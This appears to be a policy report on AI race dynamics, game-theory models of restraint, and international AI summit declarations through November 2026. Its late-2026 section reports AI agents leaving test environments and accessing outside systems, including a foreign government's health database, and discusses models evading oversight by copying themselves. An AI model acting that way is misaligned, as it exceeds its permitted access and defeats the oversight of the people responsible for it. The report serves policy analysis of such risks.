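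In the Armstrong model, a team that chooses more safety automatically becomes slower. A real rule could require safety work without limiting how fast developers go.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats speed and safety work as separate choices. In the main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule limited the computing power all three used to make models more capable, with the limit set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

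Making each company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Each company still gains as much as before from arriving first. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

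The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. But a large gap between the two kinds of rule is plausible if safety research needs time as well as computing power, as it does in the model. A testing requirement would slow development somewhat if a developer had to pass the test before continuing.

### Two kinds of game

Whether rivals can agree on restraint depends on what each would do if sure the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

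The same payoffs as before can produce either game. Suppose two equally capable countries, A and B, have an enmity of 0.5. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a payoff of 0.75. A country that races alone is sure to win but may cause a disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

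With a 10% risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.90 |
| **A races** | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.68, 0.68 |

If B holds back, A gets 0.90 by racing and 0.75 by holding back. If B races, A again does better by racing. Both therefore race and each get 0.68.

With a 40% risk, it becomes an assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
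|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| **A races** | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Now A does better by holding back if B does, because winning isn't worth a 40% chance of disaster. But if A expects B to race, A will race too. There are two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one happens depends on whether A and B trust each other.

This example is an assurance game whenever the risk of disaster is greater than e/2. For an agreement to hold, it may then be enough for each side to show convincingly that it is holding back, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

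Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits AI competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one, so the risk of misalignment does little to discourage racing.

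*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. It argues that both the United States and China would prefer not to build such a system if there were a non-negligible chance that it would cause a war, escape control or disrupt their political systems. In the example above, a small chance is enough to deter them only if leaders consider losing the race much less bad than a disaster. The risk has to exceed 5% if they consider losing a tenth as bad, and 50% if they consider it just as bad.

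*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar threshold. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each on average. Two who always develop unsafely earn 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Players therefore do better if both develop safely once the maximum risk of disaster is above about 13%, although developing unsafely always earns more within a single round.

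Governments may also face different games in different parts of a negotiation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, governments may find it easier to agree on how to test models than on how fast to develop them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. A disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both companies race when the danger is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, as in an assurance game. Faster safety research favours restraint, but the companies may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

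Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one company can build a larger lead before the other responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, disclosing internal models early could help sustain restraint, although Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it could also intensify a close and decisive race.

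### Whether there is a race at all

All these models assume that the competitors want the same prize. Two guests on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) think this assumption oversimplifies relations between the United States and China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, says American developers are focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do virtually any mental task a person can. He says Chinese leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy, from factories to health care.

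R. David Edelman, a former White House official, adds that US officials often use the idea of a race to justify policies they already favour. The podcast's host notes that the Trump administration uses it to argue that the country needs more energy and less regulation of AI companies.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that abandoning safeguards in the AI race brings neither a lasting advantage nor greater security, because AI technology spreads quickly. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to weaken them.

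There are good reasons to think the race is more than a description. Edelman himself says that some people on both sides see a race, and that in China a political and economic imperative revolves around one. According to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AGI race is likely to intensify as part of wider competition between the two countries. Acting as though there is a race can also help create one. Chan says American chip controls have slowed Chinese AI developers but also pushed China to build its own chip industry.

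Competitors with different goals can still race if they fear falling behind. If Chinese leaders mainly want to use AI in factories, an American lead in AGI should worry them less, which in the models means lower enmity and more room for safety. But American officials who believe that China is racing may still resist delays. Chan also describes a race among American developers to reach AGI first, which would put pressure on safety even if China had no interest in AGI. The case that a race exists is therefore stronger for companies than for the two governments.

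### What AI risk experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds of a Delphi survey from September to November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states rush AI into use for economic or strategic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one. Their average rating for its severity over five years was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk.

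These experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study.

That drop suggests that the experts think competitive pressure can be reduced. They had to decide for themselves which measures to imagine and may have had very different policies in mind, so the drop isn't an estimate of what an international safety baseline would achieve. The absolute figures may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than skilled forecasters do. When the whole panel chose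 its top concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

One expert participant thought a little coordination could make the race much less intense. They suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards for the industry. They were less certain that anything similar would work between countries.

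## Summit declarations from 2023 to early 2026: signatories and commitments

A shared safety minimum can slow a race only if the main competitors accept it and it changes what they do. Governments have looked for common ground at four AI summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Between the first and the last, the number of endorsers rose from 29 to 92 and the language on safety became much weaker. This trend fits political scientists' view that wide agreements tend to be shallow, but that view doesn't explain why the United States refused one undemanding text and signed another a year later.

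### Why wide agreements may be shallow

In the early 1990s, several scholars found that states mostly comply with treaties, even though other states rarely punish violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from unclear wording, limited capacity or changing circumstances. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues in reply that states may comply so well because they choose treaties that require little of them.

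They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. The local orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, yet make as few mistakes as orchestras in a district without cuts. The board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. A good compliance record is also uninformative unless one knows how much the treaty required.

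Deeper treaties are also harder to enforce. In a model of two countries that agree to cut their tariffs, deeper cuts bring both of them larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. If one country cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for n periods. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, B is the benefit of cooperation in each period, and δ is the present value of receiving 1 a period later. With δ = 0.95, even permanent punishment outweighs a gain of at most 19 times B. In the example that Downs and colleagues give, where tariffs start at 100%, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but no punishment can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

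A summit declaration comes with no punishment, so by this logic governments should put into it only what they have little wish to break.

The number of signatories matters because countries differ in what they will accept. Suppose one country would accept up to eight weeks of outside testing before a model's release, another up to four, and a third only one. A rule that binds all three equally can require at most one week, and only the first country would join an eight-week rule.

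Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result depends on all members having to adopt the same policy. If commitments can differ, the three countries can promise eight, four and one weeks in one agreement, and the reluctant country doesn't weaken the others' commitments. The trade-off then disappears for a broad class of problems. AI safety may be a harder case, because a country in a race might accept eight weeks only if its rivals do too.

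In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the trade-off between depth and participation too simple because depth has several dimensions, and an agreement can be demanding on one and lax on another. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off affects the first trade agreement among a large group, whose members want different things, but they do not expect it in follow-up agreements. The AI summits resemble first agreements because each produced a new text for a different set of governments.

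### The four summits' texts

At Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed the UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an international network for research on frontier safety. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and accepted that their policies might differ with national circumstances. That flexibility resembles Gilligan's solution, except that no country recorded what it would do itself.

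On the summit's second day, leaders of ten of these countries and the EU joined AI companies in a separate statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and noted company commitments.

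A larger group of ministers in Seoul, from 27 countries and the EU, went into more detail. They named two kinds of severe risk: models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This is probably the most demanding sentence from the four summits, because it sets a task and a deadline.

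About 60 countries backed the Paris statement. Its aims included wider access to AI, trustworthy development and sustainability, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The BBC's summary mentions no risk thresholds.

The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, uses the phrase "take note" six times, mostly to introduce voluntary projects such as a shared library of successful AI uses.

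| Text | Endorsers | Notable absentees | Wording on safety | Main undertaking on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | "Safety" 12 times, "risk" 18, "voluntary" 0 | Build risk-based policies, including tools for safety testing, and support shared research |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | "Safety" 8, "risk" 4, "voluntary" 0 | Support safety institutes and cooperation between them |
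| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland | "Safety" 21, "risk" 22, "voluntary" 0 | Identify thresholds for severe risk, aiming for proposals before the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" among the qualities AI should have | Ensure that AI's development is transparent, safe and secure |
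| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, Türkiye | "Safety" 0, "risk" 0, "voluntary" 10 | Recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry measures and policies that enable innovation |

The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". The ministers' total for "safety" also includes a heading and one mention of "social safety nets".

The table broadly fits the trade-off, since the text with the most endorsers has the weakest wording on safety. But the ministers at Seoul demanded more than the leaders did, although the ministers represented nearly three times as many countries. And in 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a text with explicit language about catastrophe.

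One reason may be that none of these texts required much of its signatories. The Bletchley countries "resolve" and "encourage", but the declaration obliges nobody to test a model. Governments were also promising things they had already begun. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in early 2023, and the United States launched its own safety institute that November, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. When these two countries supported such institutes at the Seoul summit, they were therefore committing to very little that was new.

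India's government said it had delayed the declaration's release by a day to maximise the number of signatories, according to the Oman Observer. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 signatory countries and organisations on 21 February, and the final list has four more. The final text is almost identical to a draft of 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and neither version contains the words "safety" or "risk".

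CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concludes that the declaration's breadth was "by design", because the text creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The Khaleej Times reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

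American officials declined to give their reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence is what they said around the summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*).

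Fear of regulation does not fully explain objections to the Paris statement, because the statement regulated nobody. The choice of topics probably mattered too. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that the United States had questioned the references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Both adjectives were in the title of the text EU officials circulated three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A year later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy.

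British officials made nearly the opposite complaint. They said they agreed with much of the Paris declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to another member of the House of Lords that July, gave the same reasons and added that British AI legislation must fit within a broader global approach to security.

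Some of Britain's later behaviour supports this account, such as renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit. But in 2026 Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which says even less on both points. Its passage on security says only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Vagueness about security was therefore as good a reason to refuse in 2026 as in 2025.

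A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US". But the British trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Two summits are too few to establish the motive, but the official reasons seem incomplete.

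### How Washington could sign in New Delhi

The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration after Kratsios (2026) told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

The wording of the New Delhi declaration made it easy to sign. The text does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance" or "regulation". It promises respect for "national sovereignty" and describes its projects as voluntary, and several of them also as non-binding. According to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the Paris statement had acknowledged the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios accused the UN dialogue of maintaining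 "a general atmosphere of fear".

The text also suited American commercial interests. Much of it is about helping more countries adopt AI, and American officials had come to the summit to sell them American AI. Kratsios argued that countries should gain control over AI by quickly adopting the best available technology and building on it, instead of trying to make everything themselves. To help them buy American chips and models, he announced new financing programmes, a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in export packages, and a volunteer corps of technical specialists.

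Kratsios claimed that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, but offered no evidence for either effect. The first has some support, since fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies. Kratsios did support some regulation, favouring rules specific to each sector and use as a remedy for regulatory uncertainty. Kratsios named this uncertainty and a lack of public trust as the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and called for national policies to earn the public's trust.

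Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests the endorsement may show that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation. That may be too hopeful, because the declaration mostly asked for things American officials were already promoting. On the day Kratsios spoke, the United States also signed a bilateral declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, on the sidelines of the summit (Fortune, 2026).

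The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) links the EU's endorsement to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios had just rejected. Both sides could sign the declaration because it did not resolve this disagreement.

### Explanations for the shift

The change of government in the United States is the most obvious cause. It explains the American refusal well, and it may explain why later hosts avoided certain words. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Trump administration refused in Paris within a month of taking office. Kraus adds that other leaders, anxious to calm trade and defence disputes with President Trump, may have hesitated to push AI policies that Washington disliked.

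Trump's election can't explain France's earlier choices. France was already planning a summit about "action" before the election, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models so that European companies could compete globally. Kraus connects this opposition to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former French digital minister.

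Competition for investment fits this timing better. At the Paris summit, France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, and the European Commission presented its own funding plan. CEPA describes the event as a contest over who could pay for computing power and bring AI into industry. A government courting AI companies has a reason not to host a summit about the dangers of their products. But Britain also wanted AI investment when it hosted the 2023 summit, so competition for investment can't be the whole cause.

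Brookings attributes the summits' new focus to developing countries' widespread desire to take part in AI and their fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't fit local needs. This explains why the New Delhi text covers affordable access and skills, but not as well why words such as "safety" are missing. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' detailed statement on severe risks. The G7 has no developing countries as members, yet Kraus points out that its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity also lacks the word "safety".

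The host's choice of agenda clearly mattered, since Britain drafted under the title of safety, France under action, and India under impact. Indian leaders still cared about risk. In Paris, which India co-hosted, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, according to The Wire. In New Delhi, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw spoke of "placing human safety and dignity at the heart of AI", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The declaration omitted a word that its hosts were using, probably because they wanted American and other signatures more than they wanted the word, though the early drafting history, which might confirm this, is not public.

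The summits probably moved away from safety for several reasons, which took effect in sequence. Competition for investment had begun to shift their focus by 2024, and developing countries' demands gave hosts a popular alternative theme. The new American administration then made it harder for hosts to include explicit safety language and still get everyone to sign.

### Safety work outside the declarations

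Word counts somewhat overstate the retreat from safety, because the same technical work may be described in other terms. For example, the New Delhi text has a section on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" that welcomes a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks.

Much of the practical work also continued elsewhere. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, the British government released a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who presented it at the summit. According to Brookings, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American safety institute, still convened the international network of testing institutes. A second version of the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers was also in preparation. Brookings concludes that safety persists as practical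 work on testing and standards.

In an August 2025 essay, Kraus was more pessimistic, describing similar work as "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". The examples Kraus lists include joint tests by several institutes, a memorandum between the Canadian and British institutes, and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China.

Both views fit the theory of breadth and depth. Governments that wanted to do technical work could do it in small groups without persuading 90 others, as ten countries and the EU had done at Bletchley Park. The disadvantage is that China, which endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, does not belong to the testing network. The declarations that both leading AI powers endorsed required little action from either, and the more specific safety texts of autumn 2026 again had far fewer signatories.

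## Why frontier safety returned to the diplomatic agenda in late 2026

Frontier safety returned to the diplomatic agenda mainly because of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Seven months after the New Delhi summit, leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and the UN Security Council discussed whether people could lose control of AI. The Paris declaration on AI safety followed in November. The incidents did not change the American view that AI needs no global governance.

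### Incidents and warnings

During 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. This became a diplomatic matter because at least one of those systems belonged to a foreign government. In September, Australia's Prime Minister announced that an agent developed by OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

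Leaders of AI companies were also worried. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both called for slower AI development. Chief executives may want rules partly because rules would slow their rivals too, though they could also be sincerely concerned about accidents.

So much happened in one week because most world leaders gather at the UN only in late September, although the best-known incident took place in July. On 21 September, a scientific panel that the General Assembly had created a year earlier warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, whereas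 only five delegations had done so four years before. Many of the 128 statements were concerned with access to AI or accountability for it, so the count is a poor measure of support for safety rules.

### The Call for Control

The clearest evidence that the incidents led to diplomacy is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. Its signatories say they have recently seen AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and they make three demands.

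The Call says companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing (checking a model for dangerous abilities or failures before release) and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. This is an odd request to make of companies, because only a government can make testing mandatory for all of them. No government promises in the Call to pass such a law.

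Under the Call, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Providing this access is a form of capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. This provision may have made the Call more attractive to Kenya and South Africa.

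The final demand is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (checking that others keep an agreement) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Governments could explore this for years without creating an institution. The idea of thresholds resembles the plan ministers made in Seoul in 2024.

The Call has 22 signatures from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which is probably why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Half of the 20 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration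 in 2023, so the other half were new to this kind of text.

Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September. Its demand for testing was therefore aimed largely at companies whose governments had not signed. The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration, which credits the Call with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

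Some campaigners thought the Call far too weak. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on extreme risks from technology, wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. Other proposals included criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and a halt to AI that improves itself. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). A country can require licences without a treaty by keeping unlicensed products out of its own market. But a country that did so alone might lose access to the best models, which is one reason governments prefer to act together.

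### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting that France called for 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. French officials argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise.

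Four outside speakers briefed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

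Altman proposed common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he added that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

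Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Such a ban is probably the most realistic of the proposals, since a government gives up very little by renouncing something it doesn't want to do, but for the same reason it would do little to slow a race.

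Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was more sceptical of the others' framing. He warned against fear-based narratives and thought the greater danger was an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI and mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do. Hugging Face would benefit commercially from wider use of open models, but it had also been the target of a cyberattack involving an AI agent in July. All four speakers, however, wanted better reporting of incidents.

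Among the governments, France and Britain wanted the most international coordination on AI rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and urged countries to make rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. He said of the company leaders' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

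China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international governance but had different priorities. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI's risks, with the UN as the main channel. Much of the speech concerned access to AI. Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers and criticised exclusive technology blocs, apparently referring to American policy. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. So far this position commits China to little, since Xinhua's account of the speech contains no specific duty for AI developers.

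According to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Russia, China and the United States can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, so the Council was very unlikely to adopt binding rules.

### The American argument against new global bodies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly much the same and promised that the United States would keep racing to lead in AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*; Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial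 intelligence*).

The US position predated the September meetings. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg urged governments to view AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). American officials mostly argue that regulation would deprive everyone of the benefits of AI, and Kratsios offered to share those benefits with allies and partners.

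The American position has a better argument behind it than the phrase "globalist scheme" suggests. The incident that drew most attention at the UN involved an American company, which American authorities can regulate without anyone's help. A global body would probably take years to set up. Many of its members would have no frontier developers of their own, so they could vote for delays that would do them little harm. China might also use its membership to slow American companies or learn about their models.

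But American regulation protects people abroad only as far as American politicians want it to, and people abroad, such as the Australians whose government database an agent entered, don't vote in American elections. Kratsios also treats very different proposals alike. A body that could stop the training of a model would constrain development, but a shared system for reporting incidents would hardly slow it. American officials seem to accept this distinction in practice, as the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents around the same time.

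### The Paris declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November, leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration. So did the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories commit to some measures and only "recognize" the value of others. The table lists the measures in the order they appear in the text.

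| Subject | Who | Verb | Does it commit? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Yes | No deadline; builds on existing frameworks |
| Publication of evaluation findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Yes | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure" | Yes | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
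| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "recognize the need" | No | One stated aim is legal certainty for companies |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Yes | No set format or timing |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "commit to" support | Partly | Where "appropriate and proportionate"; follows existing practice |
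| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Yes | Only operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No | Preserve the benefits of open-weight development |
| Internal monitoring and risk management | Developers | "recognize the importance" | No | No minimum level |
| Reporting of serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | No | Strengthens existing arrangements |
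| Whistleblower channels | Policymakers | "commit to offer" | Yes | Covers systemic risks, raised on reasonable grounds |

The common evaluation framework covers misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the growing autonomy of models, including loss of control. Signatories also agree to publish findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" include testing methods and results. Publication would let governments compare models and notice when a developer had skipped a test. But it is limited to "non-sensitive" material, a term the signatories don't define, and a company could easily regard its most worrying results as sensitive.

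The declaration promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards," but how much this requires depends on each country's authorities. It adds little to companies' existing duties in countries with mandatory testing, and it requires nothing in countries that have no safety standards for frontier models.

The shutdown clause is more concrete. It covers training and internal use, which matters because the incidents that alarmed governments happened during testing. Developers promise only to have the means to restrict, pause or shut down a model, and have not agreed when to use them. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

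The declaration followed a series of incidents, but its wording on incident reporting is surprisingly weak. The signatories are "committed" to information sharing in general, but on the details they only recognise the value of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". All four outside speakers at the Security Council had supported better reporting, and two of their companies signed the Paris text alongside Delangue's. One likely reason for the caution is that reporting an incident may expose a company to lawsuits or embarrassment, whereas a shutdown mechanism can be kept private.

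The whistleblower clause partly makes up for this. If governments provide confidential channels that employees can use without fear of legal or professional retaliation, employees can reveal an incident their company would prefer to hide. The clause's value depends on national law, since a promise in a declaration does not by itself protect anyone from being sued or fired.

Innovation affects some of these duties more than others. In the opening, signatories promise to protect societies while "enabling research, innovation and the wider use of AI". They then present independent evaluation as a way to build trust and widen adoption, much as the OECD did in 2019. They justify clearer liability partly on the grounds that companies need legal certainty. Safety and innovation conflict most openly in the clause on removing safeguards, where developers acknowledge a danger but also want to preserve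 open-weight development. Narrow or tentative wording limits the duties on shutdown and incident reporting, without any appeal to innovation.

### Who is missing from Paris

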